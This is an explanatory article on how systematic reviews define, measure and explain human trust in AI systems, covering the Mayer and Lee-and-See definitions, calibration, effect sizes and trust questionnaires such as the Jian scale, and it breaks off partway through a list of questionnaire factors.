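# Trust in AI systems: what systematic reviews say about its definition, measurement and antecedents in chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and algorithms

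## What is trust in an AI system, and how do reviews study it?

Trust in an AI system is a person's willingness to depend on the system when something is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. Psychologists, engineers and computer scientists study the factors that raise or lower trust, called antecedents. Possible antecedents include a robot's error rate and the user's age. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) cites one review that alone covers more than 500 studies from 62 countries. Reviews gather such studies to combine their results into an overall answer, which is difficult because the term "AI system" covers machines with very little in common.

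### Four cases

People sometimes use AI tools they do not trust. KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, polled 1,343 American adults in February and March 2026, and 29% said they had asked an AI tool about their physical health in the past year. Most of those users trusted the tools to give reliable health information, but 31% did not. The 31% is a rough figure, since it rests on about 400 people and has a margin of error of six points. Among everyone who had used AI for physical or mental health, 65% said a major reason was wanting a quick answer, 19% that they could not afford to see a provider, and 18% that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. People can use a chatbot for these reasons without trusting it. Asking a chatbot also does not mean following its advice, and 58% of the physical-health users later followed up with a doctor or other provider.

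A robot co-worker raises a different problem, because workers have to depend on it once management puts it on their line. In 2025 a humanoid robot called Figure 02 worked ten-hour shifts, Monday to Friday, at BMW's plant in Spartanburg in the United States, where it put sheet-metal parts in position for welding. BMW Group reports that it moved more than 90,000 components in ten months. Anyone further down the line depended on the robot to place each part correctly.

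Passengers in a self-driving car risk physical harm. Puma, in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*, reports a 2025 survey by the motoring organisation AAA in which 13% of US drivers said they would trust riding in one and six in ten said they were afraid to. Very few Americans have done so; in a survey of 8,567 adults from early 2026, reported by Batur and Pendyala, about one in fourteen had taken a ride. Most answers to "would you trust a self-driving car?" therefore come from people who are imagining it. Familiarity with the idea has not obviously made people more comfortable. *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026) found that comfort with robotaxis declined over the period.

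The last case involves an algorithm in the narrow sense, meaning AI software that advises or decides but has no body or persona. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Automated credit assessment* (2025), described how an Austrian customer was refused a mobile phone contract because the operator relied on an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025), and a court found that the firm had not given the customer meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The customer was affected by the algorithm's result, but only the operator relied on it. A survey about trust in credit algorithms could be about either the customer's trust or the operator's, and the answers would mean different things.

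### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude towards an AI system. Trustworthiness refers to the system's qualities that would justify that trust, such as accuracy or safety. Reliance is the behaviour of using the system or following its output, with or without trusting it.

The doubtful chatbot users show that people can rely on a system without trusting it much, and the worker on the welding line may be another example. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure trust and reliance, notes that a person may have to rely on a system they don't trust highly. People may also choose to rely on a source they trust less. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted their instructors more than AI to get things right, but often took their questions to the AI because it was available at any hour and nobody would judge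 them for asking. The study used interviews and think-aloud sessions, so it can show that this pattern exists but not how common it is. Everett and colleagues cite a cross-cultural study in which people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but shifted their own judgements about as much after advice from either.

Conversely, Everett and colleagues describe much research in which people say they trust a system but don't use it, perhaps because the technology makes them anxious or the risk seems high.

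Behaviour is a poor measure of trust as an attitude. A doctor who accepts an AI's diagnosis may have relied on the AI or may have reached the same diagnosis alone, and a log of accepted advice looks the same in both cases. Reliance can also change without a change in trust. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a paper on chatbots for health information, cites experimental evidence that a task's complexity and uncertainty affect how far people rely on AI, but not how far they trust it.

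"Trustworthiness" is also ambiguous. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* that some scholars use the word for an objective attribute of the system and others for the user's perception of it. Everett and colleagues sensibly distinguish actual from perceived trustworthiness, since a system can have either without the other. Engineers can make a system safer and more reliable, but people form their own impressions of it, often from limited cues.

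### Calibration

People can trust a system more or less than it deserves, so the useful quantity is how closely their trust matches its performance. Researchers call this match calibration.

Suppose a chatbot answers 80 out of 100 health questions correctly. Users would accept 20 errors if they trusted every answer and lose 80 correct answers if they trusted none. A user with well-calibrated trust expects the chatbot to be right about four times in five. Even perfectly calibrated users can still follow bad advice, because they don't know which 20 answers are wrong. Appropriate reliance means judging each answer well enough to accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones.

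Low trust can be poorly calibrated or justified, and it is not always easy to tell which. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) describes SWORD, a military robot deployed to Iraq in 2007. Although it was fully operational, soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly and they did not trust it to be safe. The paper uses this case to illustrate how hard trust can be to establish, but the soldiers' low trust could equally have been well calibrated.

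A feature that raises trust in a study of antecedents is an improvement only if the system deserves more trust than it was getting. Everett and colleagues warn researchers against assuming that more trust is better, citing research that documents over-trust in AI for risky financial decisions and for telling enemy combatants from civilians.

### Sorting the antecedents

Most reviews group the antecedents of trust by whether they relate to the person, the system, or the context they share. Hancock and colleagues developed an early version of this grouping for robots, using the literature and expert advice, before pooling any numerical results.

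- **The person:** prior experience with robots, say, or a general propensity to trust.
- **The system:** its false-alarm rate, or how human it looks.
- **The shared context:** whether the job requires multitasking, or whether the team has a common picture of how the work should go.

The scheme is useful, but its categories overlap somewhat. Anthropomorphism, for instance, can mean a robot's human-like face, which is a feature of the system, or the viewer's tendency to see it as human-like, which is a feature of the person. The context group also varies between reviews. *A Systematic Literature Review of User Trust in AI-Enabled Systems* (Bach, Khan and colleagues, 2022) sorts factors into user characteristics, technical and design features, and "socio-ethical considerations", which include data protection and who is legally accountable when a system harms someone. Hancock and colleagues'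 context group covers teamwork and tasks instead. If one of these reviews found that context matters and the other found that it doesn't, the findings might not conflict, because they would be about different factors.

### Kinds of review

A systematic review finds and selects its studies by a stated, repeatable procedure. Bach and colleagues, for example, searched two databases with fixed strings of keywords for work published in English between January 2011 and mid-May 2021. They had 493 articles after applying basic filters such as peer review and language. They read 67 in full, kept 23, and showed the process in a flow chart following PRISMA, a widely used standard for reporting reviews.

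These search details let readers see which papers the review could have found. The search string required a term such as "human-computer interaction", so it could have missed a psychology paper on trust in algorithms that never used such a term. The search also closed about eighteen months before the release of ChatGPT, so any conclusions Bach and colleagues draw about chatbots concern an older kind.

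A scoping review uses similar methods to map how a field handles a topic and where the gaps are. Mehrotra and colleagues studied how papers at two AI-ethics conferences treat trustworthiness. They collected 241 papers containing the word, discarded six extended abstracts, screened the other 235 and kept 43. Three researchers then independently classified a quarter of the papers to check whether they agreed. Their agreement averaged 0.62, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is decent, but it shows that even classifying papers involves judgement.

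Bibliometric reviews count publications, citations and keywords, usually with software, to show which topics are growing and who cites whom. They need not examine the studies themselves in much detail.

What these reviews have in common is that they sort and count. Six of the 23 studies in Bach and colleagues' review concerned robotics and another six e-commerce, which is a fact about where researchers had looked. In the same way, if twenty studies examine an antecedent and two examine another, the popular one isn't thereby the stronger. (Everett and colleagues do something else again: they organise the literature around six principles and make no attempt to cover all of it. That is good for ideas, but a reader can't check what they left out.)

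To learn how strongly a factor is related to trust, researchers need a meta-analysis, which converts the results of many studies to a common scale, as effect sizes, and averages them. Hancock and colleagues gathered 29 empirical studies from 1996 to 2010. Each study had to measure trust in a robot (not, for example, in a decision aid) as an outcome, have people see or interact with the robot, and report enough data to calculate an effect size. Ten papers supplied 69 usable correlations, and eleven supplied 47 usable experimental comparisons.

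### Reading r and d

The correlation r is one of two effect sizes that reviews often report. It describes how closely two measurements move together, from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to +1. If people in a survey rate how reliable a robot seems and how much they trust it, r summarises the relation between the two ratings.

The standardised mean difference, d, suits experiments with two groups. It is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores within a group. If users of version A of a chatbot rate their trust at 5.0 out of 7 on average, users of version B rate it at 4.4, and the standard deviation is 1.2, then d = (5.0 − 4.4) / 1.2 = 0.5.

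For two groups of equal size, the conversion is

r = d / √(d² + 4)

The 4 comes from treating group membership as one of the two measurements. One group's average is d/2 above the overall average and the other's is d/2 below, so the variance between groups is d²/4. The variance within groups is 1, and r² is the between-group share of the total variance, (d²/4) / (1 + d²/4), which simplifies to d² / (d² + 4).

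Now take d = 0.71, which is Hancock and colleagues' overall figure for the experiments. Squared, it is 0.504. Adding 4 gives 4.504, the square root of that is 2.122, and 0.71 / 2.122 is about 0.33. Their overall figure for the correlational studies was r = 0.26. Side by side, 0.71 and 0.26 look wildly different, but on the same scale they are 0.33 and 0.26. (With lopsided groups the 4 becomes a bigger number. An 80/20 split makes it 6.25, and the same d gives an r of only 0.27.)

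The conversion changes the units but not the quality of the evidence. An experiment that randomly assigns people to groups can show that a feature changed their trust, but a correlation can't, because people who already trust a robot may rate it as more reliable for that reason.

The benchmarks for "small", "medium" and "large" go back to the psychologist Jacob Cohen, and they are less uniform than their popularity suggests.

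| Label | d | The same d converted to r | Usual benchmark for r | Benchmark for r in Hancock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Medium | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Large | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

An effect size's value is more informative than its label, because the label depends on which benchmark is used. A "large" d of 0.80 converts to an r of 0.37, which is medium by the usual benchmarks for r. Hancock and colleagues' cut-offs are closer to the converted values, so their r of 0.26 counts as medium in their paper but falls just short of medium by the usual benchmark.

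### Why pooled results vary

If ten teams ran an identical study with fifty people each, their results would differ somewhat because each team recruited different people. This variation is called sampling error, and heterogeneity is any variation beyond it. Hancock and colleagues estimated heterogeneity by subtracting the variance that sampling error would explain from the total variance among their effect sizes. By the convention they followed, studies are similar enough to treat as measuring one effect if sampling error accounts for at least 75% of the variance. This check becomes unreliable with few studies, which they acknowledge was a problem for some of their results.

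When a lot of variation remains, the next step is to look for a moderator, which is a condition that changes how strongly an antecedent affects trust. To use invented numbers, suppose an antecedent correlates with trust at 0.50 in five studies of cars and at 0.10 in five studies of chatbots. The average of 0.30 describes neither group, because the kind of system is a moderator. Everett and colleagues make much the same point when they say that the question "Do people trust AI?" needs narrowing to "Trust which AI to do what?"

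A difference between moderator groups may not be caused by the moderator, though, because studies aren't randomly assigned to cars or chatbots. The car studies might be older, use a different questionnaire, or recruit drivers where the chatbot studies recruited students, and any of these could produce the gap between 0.50 and 0.10. An experiment that varied the same antecedent in both kinds of system, with similar participants and the same questions, would be much better evidence of whether the type of system matters.

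## How do the reviews define trust?

Two studies can report different levels of trust in the same system simply because they define "trust" differently. The word was hard to define long before AI. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of 72 definitions of trust between people. AI researchers often borrow from that older literature, and two definitions recur in the reviews, one from management research and one from engineering.

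### Willingness and attitude

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which is about people who work together, defines trust as a willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another party". The person who trusts expects the other to do something that matters to them, and accepts the risk whether or not they can watch or control what the other does. Trust in this sense is a readiness to take a risk, which is distinct from actually taking it.

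They argued that neither cooperation nor predictability amounts to trust by itself. An employee may cooperate with a colleague only because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm. That isn't trust, because the employee is hardly at risk. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but that doesn't make employees willing to bring it.

In their model, trust has four causes, which are distinct from trust itself. Three are qualities that a person sees in the other party: ability (the skills for the task), benevolence (good intentions that go beyond self-interest) and integrity (honesty and sound principles). The fourth is how inclined the person is to trust others in general.

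Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) starts from autopilots, ships' navigation systems and paper mills. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or automation. Mayer and colleagues limited their definition to parties that the truster perceives as having a will of their own, which might exclude an autopilot.

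Lee and See defined trust as an attitude, using a framework from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They classed reliance as a behaviour and Mayer and colleagues' "willingness" as an intention, one step closer to behaviour than an attitude. They kept these steps separate because an operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on. Researchers who define trust as an intention or a behaviour will confuse its effects with those of workload or the operator's self-confidence.

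Lee and See give three grounds for trust: performance (how well the automation works), process (how it works, and whether that suits the user's goals) and purpose (why its designers built it). Everett and colleagues say these are adapted from ability, integrity and benevolence, but the two sets correspond only loosely. As they point out, a system can do exactly what its designers intended even if the designers had bad intentions.

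### The same patient under both definitions

Suppose a patient photographs a mole and a phone app rates it harmless. She cannot check the rating, and if it is wrong she may have an untreated cancer. The table shows four states of mind she could be in.

| The patient's state of mind | Trust as willingness (Mayer and colleagues) | Trust as attitude (Lee and See) |
|---|---|---|
| She expects the app to be right and would skip the dermatologist on its word | Trust | Trust |
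| She expects the app to be right but wouldn't skip the dermatologist, because a missed cancer would be too costly | Too little trust for this risk | Trust |
| She doubts the app but skips the dermatologist, because the next appointment is five months away | No trust | No trust |
| She expects the app to be right and would skip the dermatologist, but goes because her husband insists | Trust | Trust |

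The definitions differ on whether a patient trusts an app if she thinks well of it but won't risk her health by relying on it. Many people may be like her. Most people in the KFF poll who used AI for physical health still followed up with a provider, although some of them surely had other reasons to go.

The disagreement is partly a matter of degree. Mayer and colleagues treat trust as a level that people weigh against the risk they perceive, so she may trust the app somewhat, but not enough to rely on it for this decision. Her answer to a survey, however, depends on the question. She would say yes if asked whether she expects the app to be right, but no if asked whether she would act on its answer without a second opinion, partly because she fears cancer. The stakes therefore lower her trust when the survey measures willingness, but not when it measures attitude.

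### How many studies define trust

Bach and colleagues found that only seven of their 23 studies defined trust. Another eight described it without defining it, and eight did neither. (Their discussion section puts the number that did neither at nine, which would make 24 studies.)

Four of the seven studies used Mayer and colleagues' definition, two used Lee and See's, and one used its own. One of the studies that cites Lee and See defines trust as a "belief", where they wrote "attitude". Beliefs come before trust in Lee and See's sequence, so this change moves trust back a step. The study with its own definition, for mobile apps, defines trust as a user's belief about whether the app could do a task as expected. This leaves out vulnerability, so by Mayer and colleagues' standards it is closer to predictability than to trust.

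*Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies from before December 2023. Thirteen started from Mayer and colleagues' definition, and thirteen stated no clear definition. The review puts one study in both groups, so one of the counts is presumably off by one.

On these figures, about 71% of the studies in Aquilino and colleagues' review had some definition of trust, compared with 30% in Bach and colleagues' review. This difference is not good evidence that the field has improved, because the two reviews selected and counted studies differently. Aquilino and colleagues accepted only journal articles that measured trust with more than one question, so their studies were probably more careful than most. They also seem to have used a looser standard for what counts as a definition. If the eight studies that described trust without defining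 it are counted too, 35% of Bach and colleagues' studies had nothing, which is close to the 29% in Aquilino and colleagues' review.

Definitions of trust vary considerably. One study in Aquilino and colleagues' review defines trust as the degree to which people consider an AI trustworthy, which is the same as perceived trustworthiness. Another defines it as the belief and intention to keep using an algorithm, which merges two stages that Lee and See separated. Ng and Zhang (2025), in *Trust in AI chatbots*, examined 40 articles about chatbots only and still found "notable variations and inconsistencies" in how researchers defined and measured trust.

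Studies that state a definition also do not always use it. According to Benk and colleagues, an earlier review by Vereschak and colleagues of 83 articles on AI-assisted decisions found that researchers took definitions from the social sciences but did not properly build them into their studies. Aquilino and colleagues found four studies that acknowledged an emotional side to trust but measured only judgements of competence and similar qualities.

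*On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) describes a "significant maturity gap" between trust research in software engineering and more mature research in other disciplines. It recommends that researchers adopt established models of trust and look beyond programmers' acceptance of generated code, which is a measure of reliance.

### Cognitive and affective trust

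Aquilino and colleagues distinguish definitions of cognitive trust, which rests on judging competence and reliability, from definitions of affective trust, which rests on feeling. The patient with the mole has cognitive trust if she trusts the app because she has read about its error rate, and affective trust if months of friendly reminders have made her feel that the app looks after her.

They classify most definitions as cognitive, because most are about whether the system will do what the user expects. They make an exception for Mayer and colleagues' definition, on the grounds that benevolence and integrity can help to build a bond. But they concede that people can also judge those qualities rationally, and this is a bigger problem for their classification than they allow. The patient could look up who funds the app and conclude that its makers mean well. She could also feel certain that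 the app is accurate because it has a soothing voice. So what she believes about the app doesn't determine whether she reached that belief through evidence or feeling.

Everett and colleagues distinguish cognitive from affective trust by its source, and performance from moral trust by its content. Performance trust is the belief that a system works well, and moral trust is the belief that it is ethical and sincere. A patient who judges a system to be sincere after checking who funds it has moral trust on cognitive grounds, while one who thinks it works well because they like its voice has performance trust on affective grounds. Aquilino and colleagues' method would misclassify both, because it treats competence as a sign of cognitive trust and benevolence as a sign of affective trust.

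Aquilino and colleagues associate frameworks adapted to technology with cognitive trust, and these frameworks presumably include Lee and See's. But Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and describe an attitude as "an affective evaluation of beliefs", so on their account trust always involves some feeling.

The distinction between trust based on evidence (cognitive) and trust based on feeling (affective) is still useful because it leads to testable predictions. Aquilino and colleagues expect affective trust to matter more for human-like systems that people use regularly, such as voice assistants. They expect cognitive trust to dominate when the risk is high, as with self-driving cars or medical AI, because people who could get hurt want good reasons to think the system will work. Their example of low risk is a film recommendation from Netflix.

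These are reasonable guesses, but the review can't confirm them. Aquilino and colleagues observe that nearly all the studies of highly human-like systems included affective trust in their definitions or questions, and they take this as support for the idea that people's trust in such systems is partly based on feeling. But it is evidence only that researchers believe this. A study testing the idea would have to measure users' cognitive and affective trust in both human-like and plain systems and compare the results.

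### Newer schemes: more kinds of trust

Banczyk and Dibbern (2026), in *The Architecture of AI-Trust*, reviewed 57 studies and found that two bases for trust weren't enough. They list five: cognitive, emotional, moral, institutional and transitive. In the mole example, and going by the ordinary meaning of the labels, the five would look roughly like this:

- **Cognitive:** the patient has seen the app's accuracy figures.
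- **Emotional:** she feels comfortable with it.
- **Moral:** she thinks it treats patients fairly and honestly.
- **Institutional:** a regulator has approved it.
- **Transitive:** her own doctor recommended it, and her trust in the doctor carries over.

Trust in one product can carry over to others. Bach and colleagues describe a study of voice assistants in which good experiences with one product led people to trust other products from the same company.

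Banczyk and Dibbern also separate three ways in which studies conceive of the AI being trusted: as something human-like, as a technology, or through its provider. This may be the most useful part of the scheme, because a definition of trust can easily leave unclear which of these is meant. If the patient says "I trust it, it's from a big hospital", she may know nothing about the app and be reporting her trust in the hospital. Banczyk and Dibbern count that as a form of trust in AI. Benk and colleagues excluded studies that measured trust in the organisation behind an AI, so the two approaches would select different evidence from the same set of papers.

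Guerra (2026), in *Conceptualizing Trust in AI Adoption*, tries to match kinds of trust to kinds of AI. The kinds of trust are dispositional (a person's general tendency to trust), institutional (trust in the organisations and rules around a system) and interpersonal (the kind people place in each other). The kinds of AI are descriptive (for example, summarising last year's sales), predictive (forecasting next year's), prescriptive (recommending what to stock) and generative (writing the advertisement). Some findings may only appear to conflict because researchers have studied different combinations, such as institutional trust in forecasting tools and interpersonal trust in chatbots.

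That's a sensible idea, but so far Guerra offers it only as a framework and a research agenda. Guerra combines a literature review with an analysis of how similar texts are in meaning. Such an analysis can show that people who write about generative AI also tend to write about a certain kind of trust, but not that users trust it in that way.

"Dispositional trust" is also hard to reconcile with the older definitions. Mayer and colleagues treat a person's general tendency to trust as a cause of trust, and Benk and colleagues excluded studies that measured only that tendency. Researchers who follow Mayer and colleagues can test how strongly the tendency correlates with trust in a mole app, but if the tendency is itself counted as a kind of trust, part of that correlation comes from the overlap between the two concepts.

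### Choosing a definition by the stakes

Bach and colleagues argue that, with so many definitions of trust, choosing one to suit the context is more useful than looking for the best one. They suggest Mayer and colleagues' definition where the system's output has a significant personal impact on the user, as in health or personal finance. They think Lee and See's may be more accurate where the personal impact is smaller, as with complex information systems at work.

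Using a single definition of trust for every AI system would produce some strange questionnaires. For a film recommendation, it makes more sense to ask people whether they expect it to be good than how willing they are to be vulnerable to it.

However, the particular pairing is hard to defend. Lee and See's opening examples are an Airbus A320 whose pilots failed to intervene as the autopilot crashed it, and a cruise ship that drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their definition includes vulnerability, as does Mayer and colleagues'. Mayer and colleagues designed theirs for the workplace, where Bach and colleagues would use Lee and See's. Aquilino and colleagues' suggestions also fit poorly with the pairing, because they expect high-risk uses to call mainly on cognitive trust and single out Mayer and colleagues' definition as the one with an affective side.

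It also isn't always clear whose stakes should determine the definition. In the Austrian credit case, the customer was refused a phone contract because of the assessment, while for the operator it was one of many routine decisions. By Bach and colleagues' rule, a researcher would need one definition for the customer and another for the operator, although both deal with the same algorithm.

The bigger problem is that if the definition of trust changes whenever the stakes change, nobody can tell which of the two caused a difference in results. Suppose researchers studying the mole app ask about willingness to rely on it, because health is high-stakes, and find that 40% of patients trust it. Researchers studying shift-scheduling software ask about attitude and find that 70% of employees trust it. Higher stakes might explain the 30-point gap, but so might the different definitions. Perhaps 70%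 of the patients also expect the mole app to be right, but some of them wouldn't skip the dermatologist.

*A qualitative systematic review of trust in technology* lists inconsistent terms and differences in how studies conceptualise and measure trust among the reasons why findings are already difficult to compare and aggregate. Benk and colleagues make a similar complaint about AI. Choosing definitions by context would make each study more sensible but the findings harder to combine. An easy way around this is to ask about both attitude and willingness in every context and report them separately. Researchers could then see whether higher stakes change what people think of a system or only what they are willing to do.

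### Is trust in AI only reliance?

Some philosophers think the search for a definition is misguided, because nobody can trust a machine. As Everett and colleagues set out the argument, genuine trust is an attitude between people, and it depends on the trusted party being able, for example, to act out of good will or respond to a commitment. On this view, AI can do neither, so people can rely on it as they rely on a chair, but they are confused if they think they trust it. One critic calls the idea of trusting AI "conceptual nonsense". Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense ‘Trustworthy AI’*, explains where the objection comes from and notes that its supporters often draw on decades of philosophical analysis of trust.

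The philosophers use "reliance" more broadly than Lee and See, who use it for behaviour. For the philosophers, it can include an attitude, such as the patient's expectation that the app will assess her mole correctly. They don't count that expectation as trust unless she also thinks the app does something like care about her or owe her the truth. So part of the dispute is about what to call an attitude that both sides agree people have.

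Everett and colleagues do, however, report a worry that calling AI trustworthy shifts responsibility from developers to the system. If the mole app misses a cancer and people say it betrayed the patient's trust, they may forget to ask about the company that decided how cautious the app should be.

Everett and colleagues reply that even if the philosophers are right about what trust is, whether people treat AI as something they can trust is a separate, empirical question. They think the evidence shows that people do. People apply social rules to computers. In virtual reality, they conform to the moral judgements of AI avatars much as they do to those of other people. In a 2026 preprint by Landes and colleagues, participants said that "I trust the AI" sounds natural, but "I trust the moon" and "I trust the number five" do not.

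A ladder is a harder test than the moon or the number five, because people give ladders a job to do. Most people would probably find "I trust this ladder" natural, even though they don't think ladders have good intentions. The other findings show people responding socially to machines, which they can do while knowing that the machine doesn't care about them. The evidence shows that people have attitudes to AI that are worth studying, but it is weaker support for the claim that those attitudes resemble trust in a friend.

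Not every philosopher accepts the objection. *Keep Trusting* proposes a framework for applying the notion of trust to AI systems "meaningfully and legitimately", in order to capture the ethical side of how people design and use them.

How much the objection matters for the reviews depends on the definition. Lee and See's definition allows for automation, so a study that asks patients whether they expect the app to help has the same data whatever a philosopher would call the result. The objection is a bigger problem for Mayer and colleagues' definition, which applies only to a party that the truster perceives as having a will of its own. The word "perceives" leaves room for Everett and colleagues' reply, because the definition applies to a patient who sees the app that way, even if she is wrong. But if she sees it as a tool, a question about the app's benevolence or integrity has no obvious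 meaning for her, and she may leave it blank or, without saying so, answer it about the company that made the app.

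## How is trust measured, and do the measures agree?

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people how much they trust a system. They can also watch how people use it, record signals from the body, or interview people at length. These methods can produce different results, partly because they measure different things and partly because all of them have some error.

### What studies use

Most studies measure trust in AI with questionnaires. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications do so. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025) reviews research on whether people trust robots and avatars less when they look almost human. It found 46 studies that relied on self-report alone and seven that combined it with behavioural measures.

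Many researchers write their own questionnaires. Of the 23 studies that Bach and colleagues reviewed, 16 used a survey. Twelve used only a questionnaire written for the study, two combined their own with an existing one, and two used only existing ones. Two of the twelve new questionnaires didn't measure trust. One collected demographic details, and the other asked which design people preferred. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), a review of studies of people and robots, found that 26.5% of studies used custom questions, such as "How trustworthy did the robot appear to you?", and 20.6% used validated questionnaires. Another 23.5% combined methods, such as a record of behaviour with questionnaires before and after a task.

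Behavioural measures are more common in research on whether people trust a system the right amount. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) examined 65 papers on that question from 2012 to mid-2022. (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues' survey of AI-ethics papers is a different review.) Nearly 40% measured trust by self-report, about 26% by behaviour and nearly 20% by both, while the rest had no user study. Researchers studying this question have to compare people's trust with the system's performance, which is easier with decisions than with ratings.

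### The most popular questionnaire

Researchers in this field most often use the Trust between People and Automation scale, a questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. It predates most of the systems it is now used to study. People rate twelve statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The first five express distrust, and the other seven, such as "I am confident in the system", express trust. To get a single score, researchers reverse the distrust ratings, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and average all twelve.

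The single score assumes that distrust is the opposite of trust. Jian and colleagues had good grounds for this assumption, because ratings of trust and distrust in their data correlated at about −0.95.

If the assumption is wrong, though, the average hides a lot. Suppose a newcomer to chatbots has no basis for either trust or distrust and answers 2 to every statement. Another user, adapted from an example in Scharowski and colleagues, trusts the chatbot to write poems but distrusts its scientific references, and answers 6 to every statement. The newcomer's score is (7 × 2 + 5 × 6) / 12 = 3.7 and the poetry lover's is (7 × 6 + 5 × 2) / 12 = 4.3. Both are near the middle of the scale, although the two users have little in common. (Someone who ticks 6 all the way down without reading also gets 4.3.)

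Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications modify the validated questionnaires they use, for instance by changing "the system is dependable" to "the artificial intelligence is dependable". There is evidence that people judge a technology differently depending on what it is called, so this rewording could affect their answers. Researchers rarely check whether the altered questionnaire is still valid.

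### One factor or two?

Scharowski and colleagues tested the Jian scale on 1,485 Americans. Each person watched a video of a chatbot and a video of a self-driving car, with one system performing well and the other badly. The good chatbot stated that a mouse is smaller than an elephant, and the bad one stated that the sky is brown. The good car drove safely through a city, and the bad one seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. After each video, people filled in the scale, which used "AI" in place of "system".

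The ratings separated good systems from bad ones. On the seven trust items, the good chatbot averaged 4.57 and the bad one 2.00, while the good car averaged 4.10 and the bad one 2.06. This was an easy test, since the bad chatbot got the colour of the sky wrong and almost any questionnaire ought to detect a failure that obvious.

Scharowski and colleagues tested whether trust and distrust are one thing. They used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests how well the correlations among people's answers fit a proposed number of underlying factors. They compared a one-factor model with one that had separate factors for trust and distrust. The table gives three standard measures of fit, with the cut-offs the researchers had chosen.

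| Measure of fit | Cut-off for a good fit | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA (lower is better) | below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |
| SRMR (lower is better) | 0.08 or less | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| CFI (higher is better) | 0.95 or more | 0.887 | 0.952 |

A two-factor model fits better than a one-factor model on every fit measure, but its RMSEA is well above the cut-off. The data are therefore stronger evidence against one factor than for two.

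Trust and distrust had a correlation of −0.70, well short of −0.95. Much of the −0.70 came from differences between the videos, because most people trusted the good systems and distrusted the bad ones. The averages and spreads in the paper imply a correlation of only about −0.46 among people who watched the same video.

Scharowski and colleagues recommend that researchers report trust and distrust as two scores and never combine them. They admit that the wording of the items could also explain why the two appear separate. All the trust items are positive and all the distrust items are negative, and some people tend to agree with whatever they read. This raises both their ratings, so trust and distrust look less opposed than they are.

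They reply that there are independent theoretical reasons to separate trust from distrust, and that the two also relate differently to emotion. Positive emotion had a correlation of 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust. Negative emotion had a correlation of 0.46 with distrust but only −0.32 with trust. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a habit of picking high numbers would produce the same pattern. Such a habit pushes every correlation upwards, making positive ones stronger and negative ones weaker. A better test would add reworded items such as "I am not confident in the AI". If answers to these grouped with the distrust items, wording would be the likely cause of the split.

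Reporting two scores is good advice either way. A reader can combine two published scores, but can't recover them from a published average.

### Reliability and validity

Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, assessed the reliability and validity of the leading questionnaires on trust in automation and robots. A questionnaire is reliable if a person answers consistently across items meant to measure the same thing. The usual statistic for this is Cronbach's alpha, where 1 is perfect consistency. Razin and Feigh ask for more than 0.7 from an experimental questionnaire and 0.8 from an established one. They also set an upper limit of 0.95, or even 0.9, because near-perfect agreement suggests that the items repeat each other. In Scharowski and colleagues' study, alpha was 0.94 for the trust items, just under the 0.95 limit, and 0.88 for the distrust items.

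Alpha also rises with the number of items, even if the new ones are no better than the old. For k items whose average correlation with each other is r, the standardised version is

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.30, a five-item scale has an alpha of 0.68, below Razin and Feigh's lower standard, while a twelve-item scale has an alpha of 0.84, which meets the higher one.

A scale is valid if it measures what it is meant to, and high reliability doesn't guarantee that. Five rewordings of "I like this robot's voice" would have an excellent Cronbach's alpha, a common index of reliability, without measuring trust.

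Razin and Feigh also mapped the terms in different questionnaires onto each other to show where two questionnaires use different names for the same factor. They then pooled the statistical models from studies that had used questionnaires with several factors, and concluded that a shared model of trust in automation is emerging. This conclusion applies to the best-validated questionnaires, not to the home-made ones that many studies use. Some of the agreement may also exist because researchers borrow from existing questionnaires when they write new ones.

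### A questionnaire for generative AI

The borrowing is easy to see in Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*. They took 63 items from existing questionnaires, including the Jian scale, and added nine from interviews and focus groups. After surveying 1,546 people in China and the United States, they cut the 72 items to 22, and then tested the shorter version on a new sample of 1,426. The answers fell into four factors:

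- **Affective trust:** "AI is my close friend."
- **Competence trust:** "The AI is reliable."
- **Benevolence and integrity:** for example, that the AI would keep a user's confidences.
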